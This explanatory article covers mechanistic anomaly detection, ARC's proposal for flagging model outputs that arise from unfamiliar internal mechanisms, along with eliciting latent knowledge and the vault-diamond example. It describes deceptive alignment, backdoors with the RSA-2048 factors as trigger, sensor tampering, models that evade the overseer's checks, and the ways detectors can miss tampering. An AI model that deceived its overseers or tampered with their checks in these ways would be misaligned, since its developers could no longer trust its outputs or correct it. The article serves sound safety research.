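# Mechanistic anomaly detection as an alternative to specifying safe reasoning in advance

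## Checking a model's reasoning without saying in advance what is acceptable

Mechanistic anomaly detection is a proposed safety technique for machine-learning systems. It flags an output when the model produced it through a different internal mechanism than it uses for normal outputs, even if the output looks fine. Nobody has to specify beforehand which kinds of reasoning are acceptable. The idea comes from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which studies how to make advanced AI systems do what people intend. Paul Christiano set it out in 2022 in *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*.

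The models are neural networks, which are long chains of arithmetic controlled by adjustable numbers called weights. Given an input such as a question or a picture, a network computes successive layers of intermediate numbers, called activations, and then an output. Training adjusts the weights until the outputs score well on a large set of examples. Nobody writes the procedure that the network ends up following, and its developers can read every weight and activation and still not know what that procedure is.

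### Why good behaviour in tests settles so little

Developers test a model before they release it, and the obvious safety check is whether it ever does anything terrible. But many different procedures can produce the same good test results. The researcher Evan Hubinger explained one reason on the AI safety podcast AXRP (2021). Training improves a model's score on a loss function, but the objective the model learns can differ from that function. Getting the loss function to match what people want is called the outer alignment problem, and getting the learned objective to match the loss function is called the inner alignment problem. If two objectives lead to the same outputs on every training example, they get the same score, and the difference doesn't show until the model is given new inputs.

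Even if a model has no hidden objective, a clean training record is weaker evidence of safety than it looks. Hubinger worked through the simplest case in *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* (2019). Suppose a model has a fixed, unknown chance of behaving badly at each step, the steps are independent, and every value of that chance is equally likely at the outset. After *n* good steps in training, the chance of at least one bad step among the next *m* in deployment is *m*/(*n* + *m* + 1). After a million good steps in training, the risk is about 1% over ten thousand steps of deployment and about 50% over a million. The risk is low only when deployment is much shorter than training, and Hubinger thought that condition was hard to meet.

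This is the easier case, because it assumes that deployment inputs come from the same distribution as training inputs. Hubinger borrowed an example from Christiano in which that assumption fails completely. RSA-2048 is a very large number, published as a challenge, that is the product of two primes, and when Hubinger wrote, nobody knew which two. A model could behave badly only when its input contains those primes. Testers can't construct that input, so the model passes every test they can run. But once somebody publishes the primes, the model can check them with a single multiplication. A model might end up like this through deceptive alignment, which means behaving well in training in order to pursue other goals later. A person might also plant the behaviour on purpose, as a backdoor with the primes as its trigger.

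### The acceptability predicate

Christiano began by requiring only that a model behave "acceptably" everywhere, not that it perform well everywhere. He left "acceptably" undefined except for two conditions, which Hubinger's post adopts. First, people should be able to live with any model that always behaves acceptably and earns a high reward on average. Second, requiring acceptable behaviour shouldn't make a hard task much harder. On this view, an honest mistake is acceptable, and so is failing to do anything interesting.

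One standard tool for enforcing this in situations that never occur in training is adversarial training, where a second system, the adversary, searches for inputs on which the model behaves unacceptably, and the training process penalises the model for each one. This fails for the RSA-2048 model because the adversary can't factor the number either. Christiano therefore allowed the adversary to describe a situation without producing it, such as "an input that contains the factors of RSA-2048". An overseer, in the simplest version a person who can consult the model for help, then estimates how likely the situation is to come up in deployment and how likely the model is to behave unacceptably if it does. The penalty is the product of those two probabilities.

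But an overseer can't run a model on a description, so it can only judge what the model would do by looking at how the model works inside. Hubinger concluded that the scheme has little chance unless people find a way to make models transparent enough for this. The test that the overseer applies to the model's internals became known as an acceptability predicate (a predicate is a condition that holds or doesn't). The advantage of applying it during training is that the overseer needn't be able to catch a fully deceptive model, provided that the checks steer training away before such a model arises.

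An acceptability predicate is a safety condition, written down in advance, that a model's reasoning must meet to count as acceptable. Hubinger mentioned non-deception, corrigibility (roughly, not resisting correction by humans) and myopia (roughly, not caring about anything beyond the immediate task) as candidates. Researchers never agreed on which to use, or on a definition precise enough to check.

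Deception shows why acceptable reasoning is hard to specify in advance. A model that predicts what a liar in a novel will say has to represent lies somewhere, so a check can't simply reject any computation that contains false statements. Hubinger added harder cases. A model might contain no deception today but become deceptive with more time to think or more knowledge of its situation, and the check would have to exclude that too. Worse, a model might contain its own working copy of the check and use it to find occasions when the overseer would notice nothing.

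### From odd widgets to odd mechanisms

Mark Xu, who worked on the ARC proposal with Christiano, began his explanation of mechanistic anomaly detection on AXRP with the example of a widget factory. The factory's owner has no description of a bad widget but knows that the average widget is good. So the owner measures every widget in several ways and doesn't sell any that is more than a few standard deviations from the average on two or more of the measurements. This is ordinary anomaly detection, and it needs only some measurements and a supply of mostly good examples.

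Xu's proposal replaces the widgets with reasoning. Developers can check that a model's reasoning leads to good results on one set of cases. They worry about cases unlike those, where the results may be bad in ways that no available measurement detects. Instead of relying on measurements of the outputs, they can try to compare the mechanism, meaning the part of the model's computation that produces the behaviour, between the two sets of cases.

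ARC states the comparison mathematically. Let *f*(*x*) be a number that summarises one feature of the model's output on input *x*, such as how strongly the model predicts that a diamond will still be visible to a security camera. Over a training set *D*, this number varies around its mean E[*f*], and certain reasons account for the variation. For a new input *x*\*, ARC asks how much of the difference *f*(*x*\*) − E[*f*] those same reasons account for, and how much is due to something new.

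In this set-up, an input can be unusual without the mechanism that processes it being unusual, and vice versa. For example, a network that has learned to add may receive two numbers larger than any it has seen. If it adds them by its usual procedure, Xu would not want an alarm, even though the input is an outlier. A model can also process an entirely ordinary-looking input in a way it never used before, and a detector that looks only at inputs will miss this.

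Most later work considers the problem faced by someone who receives a finished model from elsewhere. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026), a defender has the model's weights but doesn't know the training data or the training process. The defender also has a trusted set of examples on which the model is believed to behave well for good reasons. For each new output, the defender must decide whether it arose from mechanisms consistent with the trusted set or from mechanisms absent from it.

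### What the change gains

The most direct gain is that nobody has to define bad reasoning. On AXRP, Xu described the aim as checking whether a model is no longer doing the kind of thing it did in training, without asking whether it is deceiving anyone or interfering with sensors. He said this was "maybe an easier thing to do, maybe not, who knows?"

The detector also doesn't need a human-readable account of the model. Researchers in interpretability, the study of what goes on inside networks, usually want to attach meanings to the parts, such as finding that a group of activations stands for a face or a date. ARC uses "explanation" to mean an account, in terms of the weights and the inputs, of why a model shows some regularity. A computer could store such an account as a huge table of numbers and check whether it still covers a new case, without anyone knowing what the entries mean. For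 very large models, this might make an otherwise impossible check feasible.

A detector of unfamiliar mechanisms ought to react to any departure from the usual way of working, including failures that nobody foresaw and that a written rule against deception, for example, would not cover. Xu hoped that it would bring together two problems that researchers tend to treat separately. In one, a model stops responding to the signals it was trained on and does something else. In the other, called measurement tampering, it keeps every signal looking good by making the sensors or checks report a good outcome that did not occur. If the tampering is thorough, even a person with access to every sensor couldn't detect it, so checking outcomes would not help. But the computation that led to the tampering should differ from the computation behind a genuine good result, and it takes place before the harm,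 which leaves at least a chance of preventing that harm.

Christiano thought the technique would apply extremely broadly if it worked at all. His more exotic example was a model that honestly tries to predict the world but thinks it may be inside a simulation built to influence predictors like it. Its predictions are reasonable in ordinary conditions, but at key moments it may conclude that the simulators are likely to introduce errors. It then predicts those errors too, which makes its answers about the real world wrong. Someone listing forbidden kinds of reasoning in advance would probably not think to include this one.

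### What it needs instead

Dropping the definition of bad reasoning brings in other requirements, and some of them are definitions too.

Mechanistic anomaly detection starts with a trusted set of examples. Xu said openly that he wanted to assume this set was clean, meaning that the model never does anything bad on it, and that people might dispute whether the assumption was reasonable. The method depends heavily on this assumption, because if a few of the trusted examples involve tampering, the detector will treat tampering as normal. The model must also get good results on the trusted set for the right reasons. The mechanism that explains a behaviour on the trusted set is called the normal reason, and the detector compares everything else with it.

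The method also needs a definition of a mechanism. ARC acknowledged at the outset that it had no adequate notion of explanation, and presented the post largely as a case for looking for one. Researchers still have not agreed on a formal definition. Practical detectors use stand-ins, such as patterns in the activations, which researchers hope will change when the mechanism does.

Even with a definition of mechanism, a detector needs a standard for when two mechanisms are the same. A detailed enough description of the computation makes nearly every output count as new, because different inputs hardly ever produce identical activations, while a coarse enough description makes none of them new. Daniel Filan, the host of AXRP, raised the second problem with Xu, suggesting that a description loose enough to cover a person learning an unfamiliar board game might also cover a model that has always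 been waiting for its chance to take over. Choosing a standard therefore partly brings back the question of what reasoning is acceptable, because someone has to decide which differences matter. That is arguably a narrower problem, since it concerns differences from known examples rather than reasoning in general.

Xu and Christiano both envisioned responding to an alarm by taking the model offline and retraining it on the case that set off the alarm. Christiano pointed out that this wouldn't work when even a brief shutdown would cause a catastrophe, or when people can't work out the right answer for the flagged case and so have nothing to retrain the model towards. Those situations would need some other safeguard.

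### Scoring a detector

*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (2025) uses a method typical of the experiments. The researchers recorded a language model's activations on trusted prompts, fitted a detector to the distribution of those activations, and scored every test case by how poorly it fitted. They evaluated the detector by its AUROC, the probability that it scores a random anomalous case above a random normal one. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

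AUROC is convenient because it can be calculated without choosing the score at which a detector raises an alarm. Using the detector requires choosing that score, and then false positives, the harmless cases it flags, matter. Suppose one output in a million is dangerous, and a detector catches every dangerous output but also flags one harmless output in a hundred. Its AUROC is at least 0.99, yet over a million outputs it will raise around ten thousand false alarms and one real one. Whether that is tolerable depends on the response to each alarm, since taking a widely used system offline is much more disruptive than asking a person to glance at an output.

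### Two halves of the problem

Xu split the problem according to where the new inputs come from. In the in-distribution case, they come from the same source as the trusted set, and the danger is rare misbehaviour, such as a model doing something disastrous on one input in a billion. Xu thought a detector could then flag everything it had never seen before without raising too many false alarms. If a million trusted examples contain no disaster, disasters can't be much more common than one in a million. Similarly, a harmless mechanism missing from all million examples must be rare, so the false positive rate should also be around one in a million. If that is still too high, developers can collect more examples and retrain.

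The argument is sound for a single measurement. An already fitted detector might give each case one score and flag a new case when it scores higher than all *n* trusted ones. A harmless new case from the same source is as likely as any of the trusted ones to have the highest score, so the chance of a false alarm is at most 1/(*n* + 1). A detector that runs a thousand separate checks may raise up to a thousand times as many false alarms. Large networks have a great many things to check, and there are many harmless events that are each very rare, so the detector could need much more trusted data than Xu's round figure.

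The out-of-distribution half concerns inputs unlike the data that define what is normal, and flagging everything new no longer works there. In Xu's example, every date in a model's training data falls before 2023, and the model is used in 2024. Some quantity inside the model that never changed during training now takes a new value, for an innocent reason, in every conversation that mentions the date. A detector that treats all novelty as suspect would flag every one of these conversations, and more trusted examples from before 2023 would not fix this.

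## The diamond in the vault: asking whether a result came about for the normal reason

ARC developed its proposal around an imaginary vault that holds a diamond and is full of cameras, locks and other equipment. The equipment is too complicated for people to operate well, so an AI system operates it for them. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) had introduced the vault a year earlier to illustrate a problem that Christiano and Xu later hoped to solve with mechanistic anomaly detection.

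The core of the system is a predictor, a model that takes the camera footage so far and a possible sequence of actions and outputs the footage that would follow. People judge how good some of these predicted videos look, and another model learns to imitate their judgements. The system then searches through many action sequences and carries out the one with the best-looking prediction.

This lets the system protect the diamond with plans that nobody could have devised or even understood. But some plans produce good footage without protecting the diamond. A robber might leave a fake on the pedestal, or the system might put a picture of the diamond in front of the camera. If the predicted footage is the same, the search can't distinguish these plans from good ones.

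Adding cameras makes tampering harder, and Christiano and colleagues favoured it, but they didn't want safety to depend on staying ahead of a system that searches for ways around every sensor. Sending a person to inspect the vault just adds another sensor, since a capable enough system could incapacitate the inspector and write the report itself.

### Asking the predictor what happened

If the predictor correctly forecasts what a tampered camera will show, its calculations presumably take the tampering into account. Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) is the problem of training a model to report information like this, which affects its predictions but doesn't appear in them.

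The obvious method is to attach a reporter, a second output that shares the predictor's internal computation and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" Developers train it on scenes simple enough for people to be sure of the answer, and hope it will also answer correctly about scenes that people can't judge.

Christiano and colleagues described two reporters that this training can't tell apart. The direct translator converts the predictor's picture of the world into human terms. If the predictor tracks what occupies each point in space, for example, the translator would search those points to see whether the diamond is in the vault or in a robber's bag. The human simulator uses only the actions and the predicted video to work out what a person watching would conclude. The two give the same answers on every scene that people judge correctly, so they get the same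 score. After successful tampering, the translator reports that the diamond is gone, while the simulator reports that it is safe. If people make mistakes in the training data, the simulator scores better because it reproduces them.

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, proved a general version of this. They replaced the human simulator with an "evaluation simulator", which gives whatever answer the evaluation process would mark as correct, whether or not the evaluator is a person. If the evaluator's mistakes during training follow a learnable pattern, every system capable enough to keep maximising its training score when conditions change is an evaluation simulator.

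The problem remains even if every training label is correct. Suppose an engineer correctly labels every piece of code in the training set as working or broken, but would miss subtler bugs that come up later. A model trained on those labels may learn to recognise broken code, or it may become an evaluation simulator, which predicts what the engineer would say. The second theorem of Friedl and colleagues shows that any training method with no preference among the systems that do best in training may produce the evaluation simulator, though it doesn't give a probability. The theorem covers only methods that judge a system by its behaviour alone, so it doesn't rule out methods that examine how the answers come about.

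ARC's 2021 report on eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) suggested that developers might be able to tell the direct translator from the human simulator by tracing why each reporter's answers are consistent. People expect a reporter's answers to fit together, since a diamond that is in the room after ten minutes is probably still there after eleven. The direct translator's answers fit together because the predictor's model of the world does, while the human simulator's fit together because it looks for a coherent story that matches the video. Christiano and colleagues were more excited about this idea than about their others, but admitted that they couldn't say what a "reason" was. Over the following year, the idea became almost all of ARC's approach to ELK.

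### Explaining a prediction

The 2022 proposal does not use the reporter. Developers start from a trusted set of cases in which the model predicts that the diamond will stay on camera, and the diamond does stay on camera because it really is in the vault. The predicted images follow a very specific pattern in which millions of pixels form a diamond, the views from different camera angles are consistent, and the diamond's shape and position stay the same from one frame to the next. Something in the predictor's computation must produce this pattern.

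In ARC's sense, an explanation of why a predictor predicts that diamonds will stay put depends on its particular weights. Training on real footage, in which diamonds do stay put, is too general an explanation because it applies to any well-trained predictor, however it works inside. In one predictor, persistent objects might be a basic ingredient. Another might simulate light reflecting off atoms, with objects persisting only as a complicated consequence of the physics. ARC didn't expect to prove that such a computation gives stable diamonds, and hoped for a looser kind of argument, either its own heuristic arguments or a technique from Redwood Research called causal scrubbing.

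Suppose the normal explanation for the footage is that the cameras pick up light from the same stable arrangement of atoms in every frame. A robber then swaps the diamond for a fake between two frames. The footage doesn't change, but the explanation no longer applies because the arrangement of atoms has changed. The picture stayed the same only because the robber chose a matching fake. If the robber feeds a recording to the cameras instead, a different part of the explanation fails, because no light from the diamond reaches them.

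Christiano argued that even an atom-for-atom replica of the diamond wouldn't appear on camera for the normal reason. Normally the atoms stay where they are because small disturbances can't dislodge them, but with a replica, an enormous disturbance happened to end in the same arrangement. He suspected that nobody could steal the diamond and still have it appear on camera for the normal reason. If someone could, he thought it plausible to define what they did as not stealing the diamond.

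ARC also proposed miniature versions that researchers could inspect completely. One uses the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to fixed rules, in which a small pattern called a glider moves diagonally. Two sensors sit 50 rows and 50 columns apart. In every trusted example, the second sensor detects a live cell 200 steps after the first because one glider has passed both. In the anomalous case, two separate gliders hit the sensors 200 steps apart by coincidence, so the readings are identical even though nothing has travelled from one sensor to the other.

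Formally, the question is how much of *f*(*x*\*) − E[*f*] the normal reasons account for. In the vault, let *f*(*x*) be 1 if the predictor expects the diamond to be visible after plan *x* and 0 otherwise. Some plans in the trusted set *D* fail and the diamond visibly disappears, so the mean E[*f*] might be 0.6. A new plan *x*\* with *f*(*x*\*) = 1 is then 0.4 above the mean. Suppose the successful plans in *D* differ from the failures only in locking the door in time. If *x*\* also locks the door in time, the normal reason accounts for the whole 0.4. If *x*\* instead leaves the door open and puts a picture in front of the camera, the normal reason accounts for none of it.

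### Scoring an input when nobody knows which reasons are bad

A large model will probably have many reasons for expecting the diamond to appear, and some of them may be bad. Even if the trusted set contains no tampering, the best explanation of the predictor's behaviour may include a small chance of tampering. Developers therefore can't treat the whole explanation as good, and they don't know which parts to remove.

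ARC dealt with this by considering the worst case. In the simplest version, the diamond can appear safe for *n* different reasons, of which only one operates at a time. The reasons have probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₙ, which add up to *P*. The developers choose a small number ε that they believe is at least as large as the share of *P* due to bad reasons. They don't have to identify those reasons.

Any set of reasons that accounts for at least (1 − ε)*P* is "plausibly good", meaning it might be the complete set of good reasons. For a new input, the detector calculates how much of the diamond's safe appearance each plausibly good set explains, and takes the smallest result as the score. A low score is suspicious because the diamond may appear safe for reasons outside the good set.

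Suppose the diamond stays on camera because the locks hold (probability 0.5), a guard turns the robber away (0.3), an alarm scares the robber off (0.1995), or somebody has tampered with the cameras (0.0005). These probabilities add up to 1. The detector has only the four numbers, and the descriptions are there for the reader.

With ε = 0.001, a plausibly good set must account for at least 0.999. The locks, guard and alarm together account for 0.9995, so they form a plausibly good set without the tampering. This set explains nothing about a new input in which tampering keeps the diamond on camera, so the input scores 0 and the detector flags it. If the alarm is responsible instead, the input scores 1 and passes, because the other three reasons account for only 0.8005 and every plausibly good set must therefore include the alarm.

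With ε = 0.25, a set needs only 0.75. The three reasons other than the alarm now qualify, so the detector flags every case that depends on the alarm, about a fifth of ordinary cases. Setting ε too low causes the opposite error. At ε = 0.0001, the three good reasons fall short of the required 0.9999, so every plausibly good set has to include tampering, and the detector doesn't flag it.

| Reason the diamond appears safe | Probability | ε = 0.0001 | ε = 0.001 | ε = 0.25 |
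|---|---|---|---|---|
| Locks hold | 0.5 | passes | passes | passes |
| Guard turns robber away | 0.3 | passes | passes | passes |
| Alarm scares robber off | 0.1995 | passes | passes | flagged |
| Cameras tampered with | 0.0005 | passes | flagged | flagged |

The largest set that leaves out reason *k* accounts for *P* − *p*ₖ, which is enough exactly when *p*ₖ is at most ε*P*, so the detector flags a reason when its share of the total is ε or less. In this example, any ε from 0.0005 to just under 0.1995 separates tampering from everything else, so the developers' estimate can be off by a factor of several hundred and still work.

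The method assumes that every good reason is more common than all the bad ones put together, because the detector has information only about which reasons are rare, not which are bad. A good reason that never occurred in the trusted set, such as a new way of stopping a robber, violates this assumption.

### Why the reasons can't be divided too finely

Real explanations don't come as a list of separate reasons, so for the general case ARC proposed finding one explanation π of the behaviour on the trusted set and considering its sub-explanations, each of which includes only some of the mechanisms in π. A sub-explanation is plausibly good if it still explains 1 − ε of the trusted behaviour. The score is again the smallest amount of the behaviour on the new input that any plausibly good sub-explanation explains.

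This depends on which sub-explanations are allowed. If they could accept or reject individual cases, one could take the full explanation and remove only the part that deals with a given new input. The remainder would still explain almost all of the trusted set, so it would be plausibly good, but it would explain nothing about the new input. Every input would then score 0, and the detector would flag everything. ARC therefore required that choosing a sub-explanation be like choosing terms from a sum. In the four-reason example, one may drop the alarm for all cases, but not for a single new case.

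A model that really does have that many mechanisms causes similar trouble without any cherry-picking. In ARC's example, there are a billion equally important kinds of object permanence (the expectation that things continue to exist), and ε is one in a billion. Any one kind can be left out because the others still account for exactly 1 − ε. If the diamond stays on camera because of the kind that was left out, the detector can't distinguish this from tampering.

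ARC called such failures mild and manageable, but in this extreme example the rule flags every ordinary case because every kind is equally rare. More generally, each of *N* reasons can raise the false positive rate (the proportion of ordinary cases that the detector flags) by up to ε, for a total of up to *N*ε.

ARC suggested two remedies. The first is to lower ε to half a billionth, which would let all billion kinds of object permanence pass, but the developers would then have to make sure that tampering accounts for less than half a billionth of the trusted behaviour. The second is to ask the AI for a range of plans in which the reasons occur in roughly their normal proportions. A single rare kind of object permanence would make up very little of that range, so leaving it out would hardly lower the score.

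### Whether the normal explanation can survive a theft

Several researchers questioned the proposal in the comments below ARC's post. Ramana Kumar pointed out that π describes the predictor's circuits and not diamonds. The apparent object permanence in π might be a group of circuits that happen to act like it on the trusted set. On a new input, those circuits could operate as usual, and π would still explain the prediction, even though the diamond was gone.

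Christiano replied that the test checks every sub-explanation that covers the trusted behaviour, so it still works if some of them also cover the theft, as long as at least one doesn't. He was willing to assume that the predictor's concepts were as alien as possible, but he couldn't think of a concrete theft that every sub-explanation would cover, and he asked for examples.

Kumar then argued that no example could count against the proposal. A counterexample needs a predictor that "knows" the diamond is unsafe while the usual explanation for its prediction still applies. But if knowing means that the danger is part of the explanation, the two conditions contradict each other. Christiano answered that researchers could drop the word "know" and look for any model that carries out a complex plan to tamper with sensors while no explanation distinguishes this from the normal case. Once ARC had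 an algorithm, they could also test it on real models with backdoors or tampered sensors.

This answers the charge in principle, but the most decisive test can't be run until someone defines "explanation". A member of the Alignment Research Center writes in *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026) that nobody has yet turned the idea into a well-defined conjecture and that work on it is mostly on hold.

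Charlie Steiner worried that if a second AI has to judge whether the first is reasoning normally, a third may have to check the second, and so on. Christiano said that the plan had no second AI. The detector searches for an explanation of the trusted behaviour, and then for a sub-explanation that covers almost all of that behaviour but not the new input. Given a precise definition of "explanation", a computer could mechanically check the result of either search, so nobody would have to trust whatever found it.

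### An unlabelled part of the network as the explanation

Erik Jenner, a researcher outside ARC, gave a version in April 2024 that doesn't rely on heuristic arguments. He began with interpretability and then removed the part that requires human understanding.

Suppose the predictor works in two stages. It first predicts which of three situations will result: the diamond is safe, the diamond is gone but a screen hides its absence, or the diamond is gone and there is no screen. It then predicts that the camera will show a diamond if either of the first two situations holds, so this second stage uses a single OR.

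Researchers who study this network only on trusted inputs will find the part for a safe diamond and see that it leads to the picture of a diamond. They will also notice another part feeding into the OR, but they needn't find out what it does because it never makes a difference on these inputs. On every trusted input, their partial account explains each step from the steps before it. When an input with a screen arrives, the OR is true but the only cause in their account is false. Something they haven't studied must have produced the result, which is enough to raise an alarm.

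The check doesn't use the fact that one part of the network represents a safe diamond. Without any labels, researchers still have a diagram of which parts normally matter and how they are connected, and they can still see when it fails to account for an output. In Jenner's version, this unlabelled diagram is the explanation. It is a subgraph, a selection of the nodes and connections in the network's full computation. Each node can be a single neuron or a group of neurons.

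The subgraph does the same job as a plausibly good set in ARC's algorithm. The connection from the screen to the picture contributes nothing on trusted inputs, so a subgraph without it still explains everything the network does on those inputs. Jenner's version is easier to try, because researchers already have automatic methods for finding the parts of a network that produce a behaviour, and could skip interpreting them. But the toy network has only a handful of nodes, and the tampering has its own node. In a large network, researchers would have to search through a vast number of possible subgraphs, and the same neurons may be involved in both the normal mechanism and the tampering.

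### A model that predicts what people would see

Jenner's example also assumes that the network works out whether the diamond is safe. If it has learned only to predict what a person would see, a search for the normal mechanism will find the one that makes this prediction. That mechanism works in exactly the same way on a tampered scene, so the detector has nothing to flag. The human simulator, which was the main obstacle to training an honest reporter, seems to defeat mechanistic anomaly detection too.

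When a reader raised this point, Jenner accepted it and said he had passed over the difficulty. He distinguished situations that people can check, given enough effort, from those they can't. If people can check, they may be able to assemble a trusted set broad enough for the detector to flag everything new, as in Xu's in-distribution case.

If people can't check, the detector has to generalise from easy trusted cases to hard ones, and Jenner agreed that this requires something extra. That might be interpretability, which could reveal that part of the model represents a human observer, or some special feature of tampering, such as the need to fool each sensor separately. He was far from confident in the second approach and thought the first was speculative too, but he saw some advantage in having two approaches that wouldn't necessarily fail together.

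The strength of the objection depends on what the model predicts and how far back the explanation goes. The human simulator of 2021 was a reporter that got its video from a predictor, which had to forecast footage from tampered cameras correctly. The tampered scene looks normal if the explanation covers only the reporter, but an explanation that goes back to the planned actions includes a new step, in which the tampering produced the video.

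Another of Jenner's examples shows where the objection is strongest. AIs run a company, a human auditor inspects it, and a model learns to predict the auditor's verdict. In the trusted cases, the auditor is satisfied because the company has done nothing seriously wrong. Later the company forges its accounts, and the model correctly predicts that the auditor will be satisfied. If the model detects the forgery and then predicts that the auditor will miss it, its computation contains a step that never mattered before, and a detector could find that step. But if the model just reads the accounts as the auditor would, it doesn't detect the forgery, so its computation contains no anomaly to find.

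### Primes and their imitators

Even when two mechanisms differ, it may be too hard to tell which one produced a given output. Christiano discusses this possibility in the Alignment Research Center's *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?*, and his best example comes from number theory.

The Fermat test checks whether a number *n* is prime. It raises a random smaller number *a* to the power *n* and divides the result by *n*. If the remainder is *a*, then *n* passes. Every prime passes, and nearly every other number fails after a few tries. But a few composite numbers, the Carmichael numbers, pass for every *a*. The smallest is 561, which is 3 × 11 × 17. It passes because subtracting 1 from each of these prime factors gives 2, 10 and 16, which all happen to divide 560, or 561 − 1.

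Passing the test corresponds to the diamond appearing on camera, being prime corresponds to the diamond being safe, and Carmichael numbers correspond to tampering. Carmichael numbers are so rare that ordinarily nobody would come across one. But suppose an AI searches for a number that passes the test and also has a property that is rare among primes but common among composites. It may well return a Carmichael number. Similarly, a system that searches for plans with good footage may find one that involves tampering, even if a random plan almost never would.

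This isn't a true counterexample, because mathematicians have better tests that separate primes from Carmichael numbers. Christiano knew of no case in which two clearly different mechanisms lead to the same result and no efficient method can tell them apart. He was worried because nobody has an automatic way to get from the Fermat test to the better ones. Until the 1970s people had only the Fermat test, and a training process might likewise find a predictor without finding any way to separate its mechanisms.

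He gave about a 20% chance that some precise version of "all distinct mechanisms are distinguishable" is both true and strong enough to rule out sensor tampering. If no such principle holds, other approaches have the same problem. Developers can't train a reporter to recognise tampering if no efficient procedure recognises it, and interpretability researchers could understand the whole network and still not know which mechanism produced a particular prediction.

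## A robbery stopped in a new way: separating novel good solutions from tampering

If no efficient method can tell two mechanisms apart, a detector will miss some tampering. But a detector that separates mechanisms very well may raise a false alarm whenever an AI system does something good that it never had to do before.

### Three ways for the diamond to look safe

In an appendix to the 2022 proposal, ARC added a pressure plate under the diamond and listed three ways the camera and the plate could both indicate that nothing has happened: nobody tries to steal the diamond; somebody tries, but the AI stops the theft with a clever defence; or a robber takes the diamond and tampers with both sensors to hide the theft.

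An anomaly detector should flag tampering but not a new way of stopping a robbery. Christiano thought that the ε algorithm, which flags any reason that contributes too little to the trusted behaviour, could probably tell the two apart. But it may flag a successful defence too if nobody attempts a robbery in any trusted example. The predictor may be able to work out how a defence would go, but defences account for none of the safe-looking diamonds in the trusted set, so a plausibly good set of reasons can leave them out. When the AI stops its first robber, that set explains nothing about the result, so the score is 0, just as it is for tampering.

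Changing ε doesn't help, because defences and tampering both have a frequency of zero in the trusted set. Developers could stage some robberies and add them to the set, but that covers only the kinds of defence they thought to stage.

Daniel Filan raised the problem with Xu on AXRP, using a hypothetical in which the devil announces that the AI can keep the diamond safe only by playing him at chess. Xu agreed that if the AI had always protected the diamond by building walls, playing chess would probably be a different mechanism, and he considered this the heart of the out-of-distribution problem. He gave a similar example with higher stakes, in which a meteor is about to hit the Earth. People will want an AI to do something unprecedented to deflect it, but a different AI might use the distraction to start a rebellion, and both would have stopped doing what they did in training.

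### How often good behaviour would set off the alarm

David Matolcsi, who worked at ARC as a theoretical researcher from October 2023 to January 2025, described a more elaborate robbery in a 2025 critique of its plans. A robber builds a swarm of nanobots to steal the diamond. The AI builds its own swarm and shoots down the robber's nanobots, and the diamond falls back into place without leaving the vault. No trusted example contains nanobots. Matolcsi found it hard to believe that any definition would count sensor tampering as anomalous but this battle, with its novel physics, as normal.

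His colleagues agreed that a detector based only on a set of examples would probably flag the nanobots, but they disagreed with him about more ordinary robberies. Matolcsi expected constant false positives, even when a robber merely brought a somewhat different drill. The others thought it would take something more outlandish to trigger an alarm, provided the AI was otherwise harmless and wasn't tampering. Matolcsi wasn't sure this was a meaningful disagreement, because nobody had an algorithm whose false positives they could count. Still, the frequency of false positives matters a great deal in practice, because people could investigate alarms raised by events as unusual as a nanobot war but couldn't investigate one for every new drill.

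In a comment on the 2022 post, Vaniver argued that the important cases typically involve doing things for unusual reasons. For example, people want AI to find a safe cure for a cancer that nobody can treat. The cure can't work "for the normal reason", because there are no earlier cures to compare it with. Vaniver accepted that the answer to "is the patient healthy?" might still have something like a normal reason behind it, but was less sure about projects such as a Dyson sphere, a structure built around a star to collect its energy.

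Christiano replied that the patient should appear healthy on camera for the normal reason but needn't *be* healthy for the normal reason. ARC had a possible strategy for this, but he was less confident in it than in the general choice of research problem. He thought deceptive alignment and eliciting latent knowledge were already hard without new situations, and that researchers were unlikely to make much progress on new situations before solving the simpler case.

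He also thought a detector with this flaw could be useful. An AI might still carry out plans that no human could understand, as long as the diamond came to appear on camera in the familiar way. Flagging every unfamiliar situation for people to investigate may be enough to catch a deceptively aligned model. The flaw matters more for eliciting latent knowledge, because there the method has to work in unfamiliar situations.

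Jenner suggested making the trusted set so broad that the detector can flag everything outside it. This would avoid the problem in cases where people can check for tampering, and he thought it would mainly help against rare, high-stakes failures. Xu described expanding such a set by having people inspect each flagged case and add the mechanism to a white list if it is harmless. That works if the world changes slowly and people can judge the cases they inspect. It wouldn't help much with the nanobots, because the robbery would be over before anyone finished inspecting the case.

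### On camera for the normal reason, in the vault for any reason

Xu's first answer to the chess game was to apply the detector to a smaller part of the system. Suppose a separate network chooses the actions whose results the predictor forecasts. If the detector ignores that network, it doesn't matter that chess is new to it. Xu didn't think this was particularly plausible. A single large network may not separate into these two parts, and the predictor still has to forecast what happens to the diamond during a game of chess, which is new to the predictor too.

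Xu's more ambitious aim was for the diamond to appear on camera for the normal reason but be in the vault for any reason. The AI can play chess, build a wall or fight nanobots, as long as the camera then shows a diamond because there is one. The diamond stands for people who are alive and well. Xu wanted an AI to be free to protect them in new ways, provided that they look well because they are well.

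A detector for this has to allow new causes for the diamond being in the vault, but require everything from there to the picture to be familiar. With a single sensor, nothing marks where that line falls. In examples without a robbery, nobody breaks in, the diamond stays in the vault, and light from it reaches the lens. Any of these could be "the normal reason" for the picture. Christiano concluded that the problem didn't seem fixable with only one sensor.

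### Two sensors and a common cause

Xu therefore added a scale that registers whether something with the weight of a diamond is present. Suppose half of the trusted examples contain a diamond, and the camera and the scale each report a diamond half the time. If the two readings were independent, both sensors would report a diamond in 0.5 × 0.5 = 25% of the examples, but both do so in 50% because the same diamond causes both readings.

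The need to explain the gap between 25% and 50% narrows down where to divide the chain. Light reaching the lens can't explain the gap because it has no effect on the scale. The absence of robbers affects both sensors, but only by leaving the diamond where it is. The diamond's presence is the first cause the two readings share when they are traced backwards.

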